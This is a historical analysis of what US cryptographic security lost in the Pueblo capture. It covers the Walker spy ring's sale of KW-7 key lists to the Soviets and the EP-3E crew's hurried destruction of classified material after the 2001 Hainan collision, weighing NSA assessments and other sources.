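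The Soviet Union could have read the exposed messages only if it had obtained the captured keys and had recorded the traffic in what NSA called a time-accurate format. NSA did not explain why timing mattered, but presumably a listener had to know when a stretch of broadcast was sent to match it with the right stretch of key stream. For the KW-37, the Soviets would also have needed the special wired insert from the card reader, which the crew had left in pieces. A KG-14 worked from the key stream of a KW-37, so reading its messages required recordings of both transmissions.

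The January keys exposed messages too. In its July 1969 report, NSA dismissed that loss as largely academic because the North Koreans had apparently captured the decrypted messages as well. This is true of the intelligence broadcast from 5 to 23 January, which was in the ship's files in plain text, but not of the messages exposed by the two KW-7 and three KL-47 key lists. Other units across the Navy, and in some cases beyond it, had used those lists from 1 to 24 January, and almost none of their traffic had gone to the Pueblo. NSA had already made this distinction in its February study.

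### Intelligence papers and broadcast messages

The loss of SIGINT material worried NSA far more than the loss of the cipher machines. Its *Assessment of the Impact upon the Cryptologic Effort* rated the possible long-term effects on American intelligence as "very severe". NSA's summary assessment of March 1969 called the exposure of American methods unprecedented in the field and warned that foreign countries might spend the next ten years changing their signals in response.

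The usual figure for the loss is 80 per cent, the top of NSA's range of 50 to 80 per cent for the classified documents. A Navy officer also gave 80 per cent when he briefed the Secretary of Defense and his deputy in February 1969. He called it his "quick and dirty" assessment, and they told the Navy afterwards that assessing the loss was NSA's job. The percentage indicates little about how important the lost papers were.

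Many of the papers had nothing to do with the ship's mission. Most of the roughly 397 SIGINT documents aboard concerned countries other than North Korea. The ship also carried some 90 statements of what American intelligence still wanted to find out about Soviet, Chinese and North Korean targets, with background on what it had already learned.

The largest single loss was the file of messages from the Navy's intelligence broadcast. For the *Damage Assessment of the Compromise of Operational Intelligence Broadcast Messages* (1969), a joint team from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Navy, the Air Force and the Army reviewed what it believed was a duplicate of the file, with two days missing. The NSA counted roughly 3,500 messages about North Vietnam among the 7,000 to 8,000 in the file. The Pueblo had no part in that war, but the broadcast sent the same reports to every ship that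 subscribed.

About 2,500 messages contained weather data that the Americans had intercepted, much of it from North Vietnamese stations. More than 200 others covered air defence and showed that American listeners could follow North Vietnamese fighters through take-off and landing times, alert status and the pilots' remarks about speed, altitude and fuel. Nearly 40 gave details of coming air strikes over North Vietnam and Laos, including targets, times and call signs.

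Most of this was out of date within days. The joint team thought the collection as a whole would do the lasting damage, because three weeks of reports from every level, from the intercept site up to Washington, showed how the Americans gathered signals, how quickly they processed them and what they used them for. Some of the messages might even have reassured Hanoi, because they showed that in January 1968 the Americans had only a limited understanding of how supplies and troops moved into South Vietnam.

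The team doubted that North Vietnam could do much about what it learned. Air-defence controllers have to pass warnings in seconds, and manual codes would slow them down. Automatic encryption equipment was expensive and took a long time to install. The team expected some tightening of radio discipline but little long-term change in what the Americans could collect. It expected less disruption than NSA's ten years of changes implied, but it examined only the broadcast file.

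The team found the timing significant because the communist forces in Vietnam launched the Tet offensive on 31 January, eight days after the capture. The captured summaries would have given those forces a good picture of American battlefield intelligence. But the team offered no evidence that anyone in Hanoi had seen the papers by then, and it doubted that North Korea could work through the whole file quickly enough for it to be useful.

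North Korea's later communications did not show how much harm the captured papers had done. DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports in *USS Pueblo Captured (23 JAN 1968)* that intelligence officials noticed North Korea changed its communications security after the capture. But NSA cautioned in 1969 that countries change their communications all the time, which makes it extremely difficult to trace any one change to the Pueblo.

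### What may have reached the Soviet Union

The damage from the captured cipher material depended largely on whether North Korea shared it with Moscow. The best-known evidence is a cargo flight. Prados and Cheevers write that a few days after the capture a North Korean aircraft flew to Moscow carrying almost 800 pounds (about 360 kilograms) of cargo, which officials speculated came from the ship. The cargo could have been several KW-7s, crates of paper or something unrelated, and nobody on the American side is known to have seen it.

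In the extract from his book at Station HYPO, Cheevers cites NSA sources for the claim that Soviet technicians examined material from the Pueblo immediately after the seizure. He also writes that Soviet military intelligence specialists inspected the ship and that several electronic components went to the Soviet Union. If this is right, the cargo flight matters much less, because the Soviets had another way to get what they wanted.

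NSA was more guarded at the time. In March 1969 it wrote that it had no firm evidence that North Korea had passed the papers to any other communist country, but that it was only reasonable to assume that it had done so or would. NSA also raised the possibility, without proof, that the skilled interrogators had been working on the Soviet Union's behalf. The joint team assumed Soviet access. A transfer to the Soviet Union seems likely, but the contemporary assessments don't independently confirm it, because NSA and the joint team were assuming it too.

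### Why the KW-7 stayed in service

The United States changed its cipher keys but kept using the same machines. In February 1969 the Pentagon's research office asked NSA whether it would speed up work on new cipher equipment because of the Pueblo. Howard Barlow, who ran communications security at NSA, said no. He explained that NSA expected to lose tactical machines occasionally and relied on the daily change of key to protect messages. Its standard assessment after any such loss was that no emergency change of hardware was needed.

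Carter gave a congressional subcommittee the same explanation in March. He said that NSA designed its equipment assuming an enemy would get hold of it, and that no key lasted longer than 24 hours. David Boak's lectures to NSA staff mention some keys that lasted three days or more, so the 24-hour limit was the usual practice but had exceptions.

The United States had good practical reasons to keep the KW-7. Tens of thousands had been built or planned, so replacing them would have taken years and left forward units without a comparable machine in the meantime. Any successor would have gone to the same exposed places, where an enemy could capture it too.

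NSA's description of the remaining risk is harder to defend. In February 1969 it rated the threat to American communications from the loss of the machines as "minimal", and in March as "zero to minimal". By July it rated the threat to future messages from that loss as "zero", although it still called the overall threat minimal.

All of these ratings depended on the assumption that an adversary with the machines would not also have the keys to the messages it recorded. The reasoning is sound if that assumption holds, because a KW-7 cannot decrypt a message without the wiring for the day it was sent.

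But the conclusion depended almost entirely on this premise, and NSA's own papers contained reasons to doubt it. Eleven general publications captured on the ship described how the United States distributed and guarded its keys, including which systems were in use, which networks shared them, where reserve copies were stored, how keys could be shipped and how often inventories were taken. NSA predicted that communist attempts to steal keys would become more intensive and systematic as a result. It also noted that in recent operations the Soviet Union had tried to obtain KL-47 key lists and rotors but had shown no interest in the machine itself, as one would expect if it already had the machine and lacked only the keys.

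In the same July report, NSA wrote that the captured knowledge would "greatly facilitate" the use of any key an enemy acquired secretly. But it treated the theft of a key as a separate and unlikely event, and so left it out of the rating. A captured cipher machine is valuable mainly because its new owner may get keys for it later. If the Soviet Union had what North Korea captured, it could use any KW-7 key list it obtained for as long as the machine remained in service, even after the Pueblo's keys were replaced.

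It would have been more accurate to rate the damage as minimal if every future key stayed secret, but severe if even one person trusted with the keys sold them. NSA could not have known in 1969 that John Walker was already selling keys, and the United States did not find out until 1985.

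## How John Walker's keys made the captured KW-7 useful

John Walker was a Navy radioman who had qualified to maintain cipher equipment and had run the radio room of a missile submarine. By the autumn of 1967 he was a watch officer at the headquarters of the Atlantic Fleet's submarines in Norfolk, Virginia, with a top-secret cryptographic clearance and excellent efficiency reports. He also owned a bar in South Carolina that was barely covering its costs. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2010), he photocopied a document at work, pocketed the copy and drove the next day to the Soviet embassy in Washington to offer his services.

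The papers Walker brought included the following month's key list for the KL-47, the older rotor machine. The KGB already had some NSA papers from another spy, and its officers could tell from the markings and layout that the list was genuine. Boris Solomatin, the KGB's station chief, then talked to Walker alone for two hours, which station chiefs did not normally do with a stranger. Solomatin explained in Crime Library's *Boris Solomatin Interview* that he had never known an intelligence service to use a sample of its ciphers as bait, because they were too important to risk.

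Accounts differ on when Walker began spying. Solomatin said it was October 1967, a date he could never forget. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that Walker and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who managed him, gave the same month, although Solomatin's interviewer said that Walker could not remember. Crypto Museum's *USS Pueblo* gives December 1967, and some other accounts give 1968. October seems the best supported, since the two KGB officers closest to the case agree on it. The more important date for the KW-7 is early January 1968, when Walker delivered his first known KW-7 key list, about three weeks before North Korea captured the Pueblo.

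### How the ring worked

Walker was an authorised armed forces courier, so he could carry documents out of the Norfolk headquarters without raising suspicion. He took them to his room in the officers' quarters, photographed them with a miniature camera from the KGB, and left the film at a dead drop, a hiding place where the KGB collected packages and left cash. The KGB scheduled only two drops a year and refused his later offers to deliver more often.

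Walker retired from the Navy in 1976 and ran the ring while working as a private investigator. His main source was now Jerry Whitworth, a friend and fellow radioman who had started spying by the summer of 1975. Whitworth held Walker's old post on the supply ship Niagara Falls, then worked at a communications centre in Alameda, California, and finally on the aircraft carrier Enterprise. He found it harder to photograph documents unseen at Alameda, so Walker bought him a van, at the KGB's expense, to use as a darkened studio in a car park near work. Walker delivered the film himself and met his handlers about once a year in Vienna.

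Walker also recruited his brother Arthur, who supplied ship repair records from a defence contractor, and his son Michael, who copied more than 1,500 documents aboard the carrier Nimitz. The cipher material came from Walker and Whitworth.

Walker's wife, Barbara, found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy, and he admitted what he was doing. She did not tell the FBI until November 1984, after their divorce. The agent who interviewed her noted that she had been drinking and recommended no follow-up. A supervisor came across the report a month later in a routine check of inactive files, and the FBI arrested Walker on 20 May 1985. By then he had been selling secrets for more than 17 years.

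### From a recording to a readable message

Suppose a destroyer sends a message through its KW-7 on 10 March 1972, and Walker has access to the key list for that network. The Soviets could read the message as follows:

1. A Soviet listening station records the whole transmission, including the random bits at the start. Nobody there can read it, so the station files the tape by date and network.
2. Walker photographs the March key list and leaves the film at his next drop, perhaps in June.
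3. In Moscow, a technician looks up 10 March on the list and plugs the thirty cords of a KW-7 into the sockets it gives. The machine can be a captured one, a rebuilt one or a copy made from the manuals.
4. The technician plays the tape into the machine. The random bits move it to the same starting point as the destroyer's machine, so it generates the same key stream, removes it from the signal and sends plain text to a teleprinter.
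5. The technician leaves the cords in place and plays every other recording from that network for 10 March, whichever ship or station sent it. Then the technician rewires the machine for 11 March.

Proc says in *KW-7 (Orestes)*, a history of the machine with recollections from its operators, that re-plugging the cords took 10 to 15 minutes. A technician in Moscow could therefore set up all 31 days of a month's list in less than eight hours, not counting the time to play the tapes.

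Keys were also much easier to smuggle than messages. Hundreds of messages crossed Walker's desk during a watch. He estimated that photographing just 20 per watch would have used more than 100 rolls of film in six months, and at first everything he left at a drop had to fit inside a soda can. A month's KW-7 key list was a single sheet, and one photograph of it would let the Soviets read every message they had recorded from that network that month, including messages Walker never saw.

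### Why changing the key every day did not help

NSA relied on changing the key every day, which limits the damage when a single day's key goes missing. But each key list carried a month of daily keys, so a thief who photographed the list got all of them at once, and could do the same when the next month's list arrived in the same safe.

Emergency supersession failed for a different reason. It works only if someone knows that a key has been compromised. The United States replaced the Pueblo's current keys within a day because it knew that North Korea had the ship. When Walker photographed a key list, the original stayed in the safe, so nobody had reason to replace the keys. Even if the Navy had suspected a leak and issued new keys, it would have sent them to the radio rooms where Walker and Whitworth worked.

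Changing the keys daily still gave some protection. If neither man had access to a network's key list for a month, the Soviets could not read that month's KW-7 messages on the network, whatever machines they had. Soviet coverage was probably patchy, since Walker saw less top-secret material while on training duty in San Diego, and the ring could copy only the key lists that its members' own units held.

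Walker claimed that he had sold mostly expired key lists, which the Navy guarded less carefully, and that the KGB never pressed him for current ones. For the KW-7, he said he had supplied lists only for random future dates. The U.S. Naval Institute doubts that many commentators believe him, and he had a motive to play down the harm. Still, the delivery schedule supports part of his claim. With two drops a year, film could wait up to six months for collection, so the Soviets must have read many of the messages long after the Navy sent them.

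### Why the Navy did not notice the copying

Laura Heath, a US Army major, examined the Navy's controls in a 2005 master's thesis. Some writers date the thesis to 2001, including Schneier (2009), who also calls it a PhD thesis in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*. The confusion probably comes from Heath's earlier degree, since Crypto Museum lists both the 2005 thesis and a 2001 master's from the Georgia Institute of Technology.

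Heath concluded that the design of the system that sent operational orders to ships at sea made it effectively impossible to detect or stop one dishonest sailor acting alone. Too many people had access to the keys. Background investigations were cursory, often late and based on hunches. Several organisations shared responsibility for security, which left gaps between them. The Navy's audits were "incapable, even in theory, of detecting illicit copying".

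An inspector auditing key lists compares the sheets with records to confirm that each numbered sheet arrived and is either still in the safe or was reported burned on time. This audit could have caught the Pueblo's keys that were overdue for destruction, but it would not detect that someone had photographed a sheet before it was burned.

Walker's career supports Heath's criticism of the background checks. When his clearance came up for renewal, he forged papers to show that it had already been renewed. According to Station HYPO's summary of Jack Cheevers's book on the Pueblo, this kept investigators from interviewing Barbara, who knew where his extra $4,000 a month came from.

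Former Navy operators criticized Heath's thesis in the comments on a blog post by Schneier (2005). They objected mainly to her claim that the Navy used the KW-7 for its fleet broadcasts, which ships received on the KWR-37. One commenter, a radioman from 1965 to 1986, thought Heath might have identified the weaknesses in key handling but had missed the technical facts "by a mile". Another said the error made him doubt the rest of her research.

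The operators are right about the machines, and NSA's inventory of the Pueblo supports them. But the mistake barely weakens Heath's main argument. A KWR-37 key card is as easy to photograph as a KW-7 key list, and one of the operators who corrected her pointed out that Walker had sold keys for the broadcast system too. The mistake would matter in an argument about the Pueblo, because a captured KW-7 could not have decrypted the fleet broadcast with any key.

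The audits gave no warning, so the Navy could have discovered the leak only from Soviet behaviour. Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, describes how Soviet intelligence ships kept appearing at the right place and time to watch American exercises and weapons tests, and how Soviet forces reacted with unexpected calm to American operations near their coasts. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, privately wondered from the early 1970s whether the Soviets were reading American messages, but he had no proof. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable routines.

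Smith, a US Navy captain, compares this with Germany's failure in the Second World War to realise that Britain was reading its Enigma cipher. The German naval service responsible for the ciphers also investigated whether they were secure, and he suspects that NSA had a similar bias. Replacing cipher systems across the whole fleet would also have been very expensive, which gave officials a strong incentive to prefer any other explanation. The cases differ because Britain needed mathematics as well as captured material to break Enigma, whereas NSA was probably right that its ciphers could withstand a mathematical attack, but wrongly took this as evidence that its messages were safe.

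### The modified KW-7

NSA kept the KW-7 in service after the Pueblo's capture. Station HYPO reports that the agency issued a modified version and sent out new technical manuals describing the changes. Walker promptly sold a copy of the manuals to the Soviets.

A modification of this kind can make a captured machine useless, because it no longer generates the same key stream as the machines in service. But an owner with the new manual can make the same changes, so the Soviets would only have had to wait for the manual and do some engineering work.

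A bigger change came between 1977 and 1979, when a new version of the KW-7 replaced the plug block with a card reader. Proc says this version allowed more settings and could not communicate with the older machines. A KW-7 rebuilt from the Pueblo's parts could not have read its messages without further work. By then Walker had left the Navy, so any drawings of the new version probably had to come from Whitworth, who served until 1983 and photographed KW-7 manuals.

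### What the captured machines added

The Walker case is hard to reconcile with the National Security Archive's suggestion that the Pueblo's capture may still be the most significant compromise ever of NSA's code secrets. Walker's spy ring supplied the keys the Soviets needed to use every type of cipher machine on the ship. It also sold them much of the technical information they could have learned from the hardware.

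| Machine | What the Pueblo's crew left | What the ring sold |
|---|---|---|
| KW-7 | Parts for at least one working machine, probably, and manuals | Key lists and manuals, including the manual for the modified version |
| KWR-37 | Parts for at least one working machine, probably, and manuals | Keys, and a manual that Whitworth photographed |
| KG-14 | Parts for at least one working machine, probably, and a manual | Some keys, and photographs |
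| KL-47 | A badly damaged machine with broken rotors, and a manual | Key lists |

The KGB also gave Walker a device for reading the wiring of the KL-47's rotors, so it did not need the Pueblo's broken ones.

When his interviewer asked whether North Korea had handed over a captured KW-7 in working order, Solomatin replied that it was "really of no importance", because Walker and Whitworth had supplied the drawings needed to build one. He is an excellent source on Walker's recruitment but a weak one on this point, because he said a separate directorate handled ciphers and cipher machines, and he cited the interviewer's own book for the drawings. He also had a personal interest in the answer, since he had received a medal and a promotion for recruiting Walker.

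His argument also leaves out the order of events. Whitworth joined the ring seven years after the capture, and Walker said the KGB had advised him not to bring maintenance manuals. In January 1968 the Soviets had a KW-7 key list, but nobody has shown that Walker had given them drawings of the machine by then. If they had no KW-7 from another source, the Pueblo's parts and manuals would have let them start reading messages months or years sooner.

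In 2001 the Pueblo's captain, Lloyd Bucher, wrote a rebuttal to claims linking his ship to Walker. According to Crypto Museum, he mainly argued that the United States had already lost intact KW-7s in Vietnam and that these had almost certainly reached the Soviet Union. Reinhold (2016), in *USS Pueblo and crypto*, finds this a strong case. He adds that North Vietnam donated the KL-7 on display at NSA's museum. The KL-7 is a rotor machine closely related to the KL-47.

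NSA's own count of KW-7s already missing in Southeast Asia partly supports Bucher, though he had a clear motive to minimise what his ship had lost and no inside knowledge of what Moscow received. But the count is weak evidence that any of those machines reached Moscow, because an enemy can capture a machine without recognising it or passing it on. The museum's KL-7 shows only that North Vietnam acquired a different machine and kept it.

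Even if Bucher is right about the KW-7, his argument does not cover the KG-14, which NSA had no record of losing before the Pueblo. The KG-14 and the KWR-37 received the fleet broadcasts, and Walker sold keys for the broadcast system. The captured equipment may therefore have helped the Soviets more with the broadcasts than with the KW-7, which has been the subject of most of the debate.

All of this assumes that the material reached Moscow. Besides the cargo flight that left North Korea soon after the capture, the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the KGB sent experts to the port of Wonsan, and that American intelligence detected an enormous fax transmission to Moscow, presumably of the cipher manuals. In 1969 NSA still had no firm evidence of a transfer, so the Americans evidently could not confirm what the fax contained. Streifer (2018), a journalist, found testimony prepared for a Senate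 committee in April 1968 that a spy satellite had located the Pueblo about 19 miles south of Vladivostok, the main Soviet naval base in the Far East. According to the same sentence, the ship was in North Korea, but the North Korean coast does not reach that far north, so at least one of the details is wrong.

A transfer to the Soviets remains very likely, but no public evidence shows that they read any particular message using equipment or manuals from the Pueblo. Station HYPO says it is still unclear whether they ever combined the captured material with Walker's. The best estimate is that the capture saved them time in the first years of Walker's spying and became less useful as the ring delivered manuals and the Americans altered the machines.

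### How many messages the Soviets read

Vitaly Yurchenko, a KGB officer who defected in the summer of 1985, told the FBI that Walker's information had let the KGB decipher more than a million messages, the figure usually cited. In a longer version of his article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Smith calculates that this is more than 160 messages a day for 17 years.

Yurchenko had official access to the case only because the KGB had briefed him to investigate how the Americans caught Walker. He had not worked on the decryption, and he returned to the Soviet Union after three months. His number is still plausible. The Pueblo's expired keys put about 117,000 messages from just two months of traffic at risk. Copies of similar keys over 17 years could easily have exposed a million, and Smith thinks the Soviets could have intercepted far more.

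Crypto Museum credits the million messages to Walker's keys and the Pueblo's machines together. Yurchenko's statement, as Smith quotes it, mentions only Walker, so the figure cannot show how much the machines contributed.

Solomatin claimed more than Yurchenko did, but he exaggerated when he told Crime Library, "We knew everything!" The ring could not copy every network's keys, and the KGB could not decipher messages that its listening stations had failed to record.

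It is also unclear how useful the messages were to the Soviets. Smith judges that most had doubtful tactical value because they were probably months old. He thinks the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own weaknesses and the next generation of American weapons. Kalugin maintained that North Vietnam had benefited from Walker's material, and some observers believe that it received warnings of American bombing raids. Solomatin, who had helped decide what intelligence went to Hanoi, disagreed. He said the KGB shared little, and only in very general terms, to avoid exposing Walker. His account is firsthand, and his reasoning makes sense because a spy who could supply keys for years was worth more to Moscow than a few warnings to an ally.

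### Did the Soviets want the ship seized?

In his memoir *Spymaster*, Kalugin suggested that the seizure may have happened because the Soviets wanted to study equipment described in documents that Walker had given them in 1967. A History Channel documentary, broadcast in March 1999, went further. According to the crew's association, which the mathematician Chris Christensen quotes in notes to his *Review of Act of War*, the producers relied on an interview with Kalugin to conclude that North Korea had attacked on Soviet orders, solely to obtain a working KW-7. The crew members, some of whom had given interviews for the programme, were astonished.

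At the first White House meeting on the crisis, the CIA director and the defence secretary suspected that the Soviets had at least known about the seizure in advance, and another adviser suggested that they wanted the ship's electronics. None of them knew about Walker's spying. Heath later weighed the public sources and judged it more than likely that the seizure was connected with it. The timing is suggestive, as is the speed with which captured material apparently went to Moscow. But the Soviets would have wanted to examine an American spy ship even if they had not planned its capture.

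Documents from Soviet archives strongly suggest otherwise. In *The Soviet Union and the North Korean Seizure of the USS Pueblo*, Radchenko found that the capture was an unwelcome surprise to Moscow. The Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, complained to the North Korean ambassador that his government had learned of it only from the press. In April the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told a closed meeting of the Communist Party's leadership that the seizure was "unusually harsh" by international standards. He also complained that North Korea would tell him nothing about its talks with the Americans over the crew. The Soviet ambassador in Washington got the transcripts from the Americans instead.

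The Soviet leaders had good reasons to dislike the seizure. They operated their own spy ships off the American coast, and the attack set a dangerous precedent. They also feared that the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, would draw them into a war. On 31 January Kim wrote to remind Kosygin of their countries' defence treaty. Brezhnev replied through the North Korean defence minister that the treaty was defensive and that Moscow opposed any move towards war.

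Moscow also could not easily direct North Korea. According to the Wilson Center's *The Blue House Raid and the Pueblo Incident*, the Soviets urged Kim to release the crew, but he refused except on his own terms. The Wilson Center's *The Pueblo Hostage Crisis* recounts that when he finally agreed to a release in December, his officials told the Soviet ambassador beforehand but did not ask for permission. Kim also had motives unrelated to ciphers. He most likely wanted to raise tension, his favourite way of justifying his rule, according to the Wilson Center's *We will fight them to the last man*.

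A secret KGB request to North Korea might not appear in the records Radchenko used. They came mainly from the Foreign Ministry and the Communist Party, and the KGB told only a handful of its own officers about Walker. But for Kalugin to be right, either the KGB risked a war with the United States without telling Brezhnev or Kosygin, or both men feigned surprise in private meetings with people on their own side.

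The plan would also have made little sense for the KGB, which had just acquired a source who could supply keys for years. The best way to protect him was to give the Americans no reason to worry about their ciphers, but the public seizure of cipher machines led the United States to replace its keys and later to modify the KW-7. It could also have led NSA to withdraw the machine altogether.

Reinhold suggests for a similar reason that the capture may have annoyed the Soviets. His example is poor because it concerns changes to the KG-13, which does not appear in NSA's inventory of the ship. But the modified KW-7 supports the same point. Kalugin knew Walker's case firsthand, yet he offered his explanation of the seizure only as a possibility. Much more likely, Kim took the ship for his own reasons and the Soviets then used what he had captured.

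## How the EP-3 crew tried to destroy its secrets

Thirty-three years after the Pueblo's capture, the Navy again sent out a crew with more secret material than it needed and almost no practice in destroying it. Of the 24 people aboard the EP-3E, only one had practised emergency destruction in flight.

The main source for what the crew did is a top-secret report that the U.S. Navy and NSA finished in July 2001. Edward Snowden leaked it with many other NSA documents in 2013, and The Intercept published all 117 pages in *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2017).

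The investigators interviewed every crew member twice and promised to use the answers only to assess the damage. They also examined the aircraft after China returned it and re-enacted some of the destruction. The government cut the first interviews to 42 hours so that the crew could be home for Easter, and by the second round, more than a month later, the crew remembered events less accurately.

### The collision and the time available

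The EP-3E was flying on autopilot at 22,500 feet (6,900 metres), about 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) from Hainan, when a Chinese fighter came up on its left side. The fighter closed to within ten feet, fell back, and then came within five feet. On its third approach it hit the EP-3E's left outboard propeller, which cut the fighter in half. Debris tore off the American plane's nose cone and damaged two propellers and an engine.

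The EP-3E rolled almost upside down and fell more than 8,000 feet before the pilot, Lieutenant Shane Osborn, regained partial control. It fell another 6,000 feet before he regained full control. Osborn, who was 26, was also the mission commander, so he had final responsibility for emergency destruction.

| Time on 1 April (GMT) | Minutes since the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0105 | 0 | The fighter hits the EP-3E |
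| 0113 | 8 | The EP-3E sends a distress call by secure satellite radio |
| 0134 | 29 | The EP-3E lands at Lingshui, a military airfield on Hainan |
| 0141 | 36 | The crew reports by satellite that it is on the ground |
| About 0200 | 55 | Osborn orders the crew off the aircraft |

The crew therefore had 29 minutes in the air and about 26 on the ground. Most other accounts give a similar time in the air. *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (Kan, Best and colleagues, 2001) cites Chinese government times for the collision and the landing that are 26 minutes apart. In an interview reprinted in Station HYPO's *Lt. Shane Osborn* (2025), Osborn said it took half an hour to reach the island. The Intercept's *Burn After Reading*, an article about the leaked report, gives about 40 minutes, which does not match the times in the report.

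The crew had only part of the flight to destroy classified material. Osborn first ordered everyone to prepare to bail out, and they put on parachutes. According to investigators, once he had partial control, he told them to prepare to ditch (land on the sea) and to begin emergency destruction. An anonymous crew member told The Intercept that the destruction started later, when Osborn chose to land, which left about 20 minutes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming* also dates the start to that decision. The investigators' version seems more likely because a separate Navy inquiry, described in CBS News' *China 'Likely' Saw U.S. Secrets*, also found that the work began after the order to prepare to ditch. Either way, the crew had roughly 20 minutes, minus the time it took to strap in before landing.

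### Training and tools

The crew came from two units. The pilots, the navigator and the operators who studied radar signals belonged to VQ-1, a squadron based in Washington State. The operators who collected communications intelligence (COMINT), the kind of SIGINT that comes from intercepted speech and messages, belonged to a naval unit at Misawa in Japan. The two units trained separately, and a full crew often met for the first time on its first mission.

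Squadron rules required destruction drills before each deployment and at least one more during it. The U.S. Navy and NSA investigators found no evidence of these drills, only signatures on individual training forms. Fifteen of the 24 crew members had come across the procedures in training without practising them, and eight had received no training in them. Nobody had practised destroying material during another emergency, such as a ditching, although the anonymous crew member told The Intercept that they had practised parachute drills many times.

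The squadron had a written plan, with a tear-off page of duties for each person involved. It listed shredding, tearing, jettisoning and striking with an axe, but did not explain how to destroy items such as hard drives. The aircraft had no shredder, and its axe was a dull hatchet about 16 inches (40 centimetres) long, meant for cutting an escape route through the plane's internal walls. An early news report, News On 6's *Spy plane crew failed to disable sensitive equipment* (2001), mentions hammers, but the investigators found that the plane carried no tools for destruction, which left it worse equipped than even the Pueblo.

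Guidance from higher up was no more useful. NSA's security directive allowed any method that left secret material unusable but did not specify one. The agency's detailed manual on destroying computer disks covered routine disposal but not emergencies.

The crew carried more classified material than the mission required, which gave it more to destroy. It had brought nearly a month's worth of keys and codebook pages for dates after the flight, along with study notes and intelligence on countries unrelated to the mission. The keys were on paper tape in canisters. An electronic device that could hold many keys and erase them quickly was available for the EP-3E, but the crew had not brought one. Osborn and the other officers did not know everything aboard, much as the Pueblo's captain had not known what was in his ship's research space. Portable computers made this worse because they held files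 from earlier missions that nobody had listed or removed.

In the months before the collision, Chinese fighters had come within 50 feet of American reconnaissance planes four times, and the United States had protested to Beijing in December 2000. But American commanders gave their crews no new instructions for close encounters and had never told them what to do if they had to land in China.

### Orders that did not reach the cabin

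Crew members normally talked over an intercom through headsets, but they swapped these for helmets when Osborn ordered them to prepare to bail out. The helmets could also plug into the intercom, but crew in the cabin left theirs unplugged during the destruction so they could move around. The helmets blocked outside sound, and the damaged plane was so loud that people had trouble hearing each other shout at close range. Jeff Vignery, the third pilot, said in The Aviationist's *The Hainan Island Incident* (2026) that the aircraft shook like a washing machine spinning with a single wet towel stuck to one side.

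Osborn could still use the loudspeakers, but few people could make out the words. Many did not hear the order to begin destruction and joined in when they saw others doing it. In an emergency, an officer called the senior evaluator was supposed to relay orders between the pilot and the cabin. He had plugged in his helmet to report that the crew was ready to bail out, but the microphone did not work, so he sent a runner to the cockpit.

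At about 8,000 feet Osborn could hold the plane level, and he decided to try to land at Lingshui. He did not announce this over the loudspeakers. The senior evaluator learned of it from him in person but did not tell the rest of the crew. Many found out only when they saw land through a window or heard the landing gear come down. Even Vignery, who had been in the cockpit during the collision, went to his ditching station assuming the plane would come down in the sea.

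### Three groups working separately

With nobody in charge of the whole effort, the work split between the flight deck, the radar operators and the COMINT operators.

The pilots and flight engineers were busy keeping the aircraft in the air. Crew members hurriedly gathered papers from the flight deck and passed them back to the cabin without sorting them. These included the pilots' emergency checklists, which were destroyed while Osborn was still flying the crippled plane. Off-duty members of the flight crew went to their ditching stations in the galley and did little of the destruction.

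The navigator put most of the cipher material into a locking aluminium carrying box. Someone then took the box from her and battered equipment with it until it burst open and scattered keys and codebooks, which the crew lost time gathering and repacking. The anonymous crew member remembered being handed a "super heavy" briefcase and told to destroy everything in sight with it. According to The Intercept, this was probably the key box. The crew should have thrown the box out before anything else, but a heavy metal box was a tempting tool on a plane with one hatchet.

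The senior evaluator, working with the radar operators, eventually threw the box out of the hatch over the right wing while three people held him so that he would not be sucked out. They also threw out most of the devices for loading keys, two laptops, magnetic tapes, some radar documents, and a few items of little importance, such as keyboards. Nobody kept a list, but the investigators estimated that about 95 per cent of the keys and codebooks aboard left the plane this way. This was a large improvement on the Pueblo, whose crew had left its weighted bags of key material on deck.

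The radar operators had less success physically destroying their equipment. They erased the memories of the installed equipment, then hit the parts they could reach from their seats, mostly screens and controls. The tuners and signal processors, which did the important work, were sturdier and harder to reach, and they survived undamaged. The Pueblo's technicians had made the same mistake when they beat on the front panels of their receivers.

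The plane also carried six portable computers, and the crew treated each group's machines differently.

| Computer | What the crew did | State of the hard drive afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| First radar laptop | Hit it with the hatchet and jettisoned it | Probably destroyed, and at sea |
| Second radar laptop | Hit it with the hatchet and jettisoned it | Probably intact, but at sea |
| Third radar laptop | Hit it with the hatchet and left it aboard | Probably intact |
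| COMINT supervisor's laptop | Hit it with the hatchet and left it aboard | Badly damaged, with a small chance of recovery |
| Portable computer for processing radar and weapon-control signals | Threw it to the floor | Intact, because the drive was locked inside |
| Laptop with signal-analysis software | Stowed it in the galley | Intact |

The second and third radar laptops had probably suffered similar damage, but the crew threw one of them out of the plane, making it almost impossible to recover. The crew would have protected the contents of all six computers much better by throwing them out than it did by using a hatchet.

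Later tests confirmed that it is hard to destroy a computer's data by hand. At the Aberdeen Test Center, staff slammed a computer of the same type as the signal processor onto the floor from about five feet. They did this once with one drive inside and four times with another, then repeated both tests, and the drives were undamaged. They also dropped laptops similar to the two COMINT laptops and had someone weighing 180 to 200 pounds (82 to 91 kilograms) stamp on them until they broke apart. The investigators could not conclude that the data on any of the three types of computer was beyond recovery.

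The investigators tested stamping on the signal-analysis laptop, which is odd because the crew had stowed the real one undamaged in the galley. Presumably someone remembered stamping on it, perhaps confusing it with another machine. The investigators acknowledged that faulty memories could easily have misled them if China had not returned this laptop and the signal processor.

The COMINT operators, who had the most sensitive papers and computers, gathered their documents and passed them forward towards the hatch. At the supervisor's station, they packed material into locking leather satchels to throw out. But the COMINT evaluator, the officer responsible for this material, believed the plane was about to ditch and decided to keep the satchels aboard, so they went into a nearby cabinet.

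Putting the satchels in the cabinet was a defensible decision for someone who expected the plane to sink, because the squadron's rules let secret material go down with an aircraft if the water was deep enough. But the COMINT evaluator did not check with Osborn or the senior evaluator, who both knew the plane was heading for an airfield. Several people who saw the satchels go into the cabinet thought they should be thrown out of the hatch instead, but none of them told the COMINT evaluator.

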